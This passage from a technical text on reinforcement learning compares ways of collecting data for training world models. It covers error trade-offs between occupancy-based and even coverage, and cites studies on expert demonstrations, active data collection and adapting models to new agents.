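In the two-region world, the best data depend on how the model will be used. Suppose again that region A has 10% of the states and gets 95% of the agent's time, that every state is equally noisy, and that the error in each state is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of visits. The table compares four ways of dividing the same amount of data, with errors scaled so that even coverage has an error of 1.

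| Share of data from region B | Error weighted by the agent's use | Error weighted evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the agent's own occupancy) | 0.52 | 3.85 |
| 23% (best for the agent's use) | 0.44 | 1.83 |
| 47.5% (half own data, half even) | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| 90% (even) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Spreading the data evenly across states nearly doubles the error that the agent will encounter. But sampling states in proportion to how often the agent visits them isn't ideal either, because the agent learns much less from the thousandth visit to a familiar state than from the tenth visit to a rare one. Taking half the data from each source is better than using only the agent's own data by both measures. The calculation treats each state separately and assumes that the agent's behaviour won't change, so it leaves out the further benefit of correcting a policy that exploits the model's errors.

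For a single task, the evidence favours data from around good solutions, plus regular additions from the agent's current policy. The data around good solutions should include mistakes and recoveries. Hansen and Wang obtained some by adding noise to an expert's actions for several steps and then letting the expert take over. Such variation can be valuable. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, adding 500 actively collected episodes to 3,000 demonstrations let a model predict a robot gripper's movement as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

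If an agent has many tasks and they are known in advance, it can aim for a mixture of the states that good policies for those tasks visit, using the version of Hazan and colleagues' method that accepts a chosen target. If the tasks are similar but not fully specified, it seems more practical to start with broad play and then collect more data where the model is wrong. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes this approach on real robots. The researchers trained a model on varied play, then explored it with a virtual-reality headset to find where it predicted poorly. They also trained policies inside the model to find errors that a policy could exploit. They then collected more data in those places and retrained the model. They repeated this process seven times for a humanoid robot.

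When the model's later use is unknown, a reasonable starting point is to cover all actions and safely reachable states evenly, with extra visits where outcomes are random. If whoever uses the model later can collect even a little new data, the first dataset doesn't have to cover every possible use. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on one agent's experience could usually be adapted to a new agent with about a tenth as much data from that new agent.
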